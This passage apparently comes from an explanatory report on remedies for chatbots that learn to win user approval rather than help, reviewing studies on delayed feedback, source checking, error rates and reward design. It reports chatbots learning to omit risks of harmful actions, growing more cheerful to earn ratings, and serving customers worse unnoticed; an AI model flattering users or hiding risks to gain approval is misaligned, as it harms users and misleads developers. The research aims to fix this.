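The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not have told that one assistant was serving customers much worse.

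This is strong evidence for waiting until the outcome is known, at least when the outcome is clear. A customer soon discovers that a television lacks a feature. But a person who repeats a false historical claim may never learn it was false, and someone who takes slightly too much of a drug may not connect a later symptom with the chatbot's advice.

Waiting doesn't help if the person still judges the outcome too early. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks. For the same reason, OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only with faults that users eventually discover.

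### Changing how chatbots earn approval

Developers could collect ratings after users have checked the answer, but the benefit depends on the check. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* describes a small experiment in which people judged a chatbot's answers with and without search results. With search results, they recognised 77% of the correct answers, up from 70%. But they didn't accept fewer wrong answers. If anything, the average rose, from 1.00 to 1.47 per person. Ratings collected after this kind of check would reward more correct answers without penalising more wrong ones. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, however, search results did help people detect hallucinations.

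Checking sources automatically would save users some work. A program could open each cited page, compare it with the claim, and, if they didn't match, warn the reader or lower the answer's reward during training. Naboulsi's procedure caught most of the invented citations in a test sample, so partial detection is possible. But none of the citation studies described earlier trained a chatbot on such a check or tested whether the check led readers to accept fewer wrong answers.

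Published error rates for each model and topic would show users which subjects need the most checking. Sah and colleagues' advice experiments offer indirect support. Seeing advisers' records stopped people from rewarding unjustified confidence, but people usually didn't look at the records when it cost them something. The University of Maryland article suggests that people who have had a good experience with a chatbot may trust their intuition over a third party's warning that it is biased. None of this is direct evidence that publishing error rates would improve users' decisions.

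Developers can also make rewards depend less on an answer's appearance. Han and colleagues made sure that length had little effect on their heart predictor, and the chatbot's answers ended up only 2% shorter in the version trained hardest on hearts. They didn't do the same for tone, which became much more cheerful. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

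If developers remove one cue at a time, the model can still use others. Rewarding correct answers directly avoids this problem, and it has more evidence behind it than any of these remedies except feedback given after outcomes are known. It limited how often people accepted wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and a related method, LACIE, reduced how often they did so. But developers know few of the right answers to the obscure questions on which users' ratings are least reliable.
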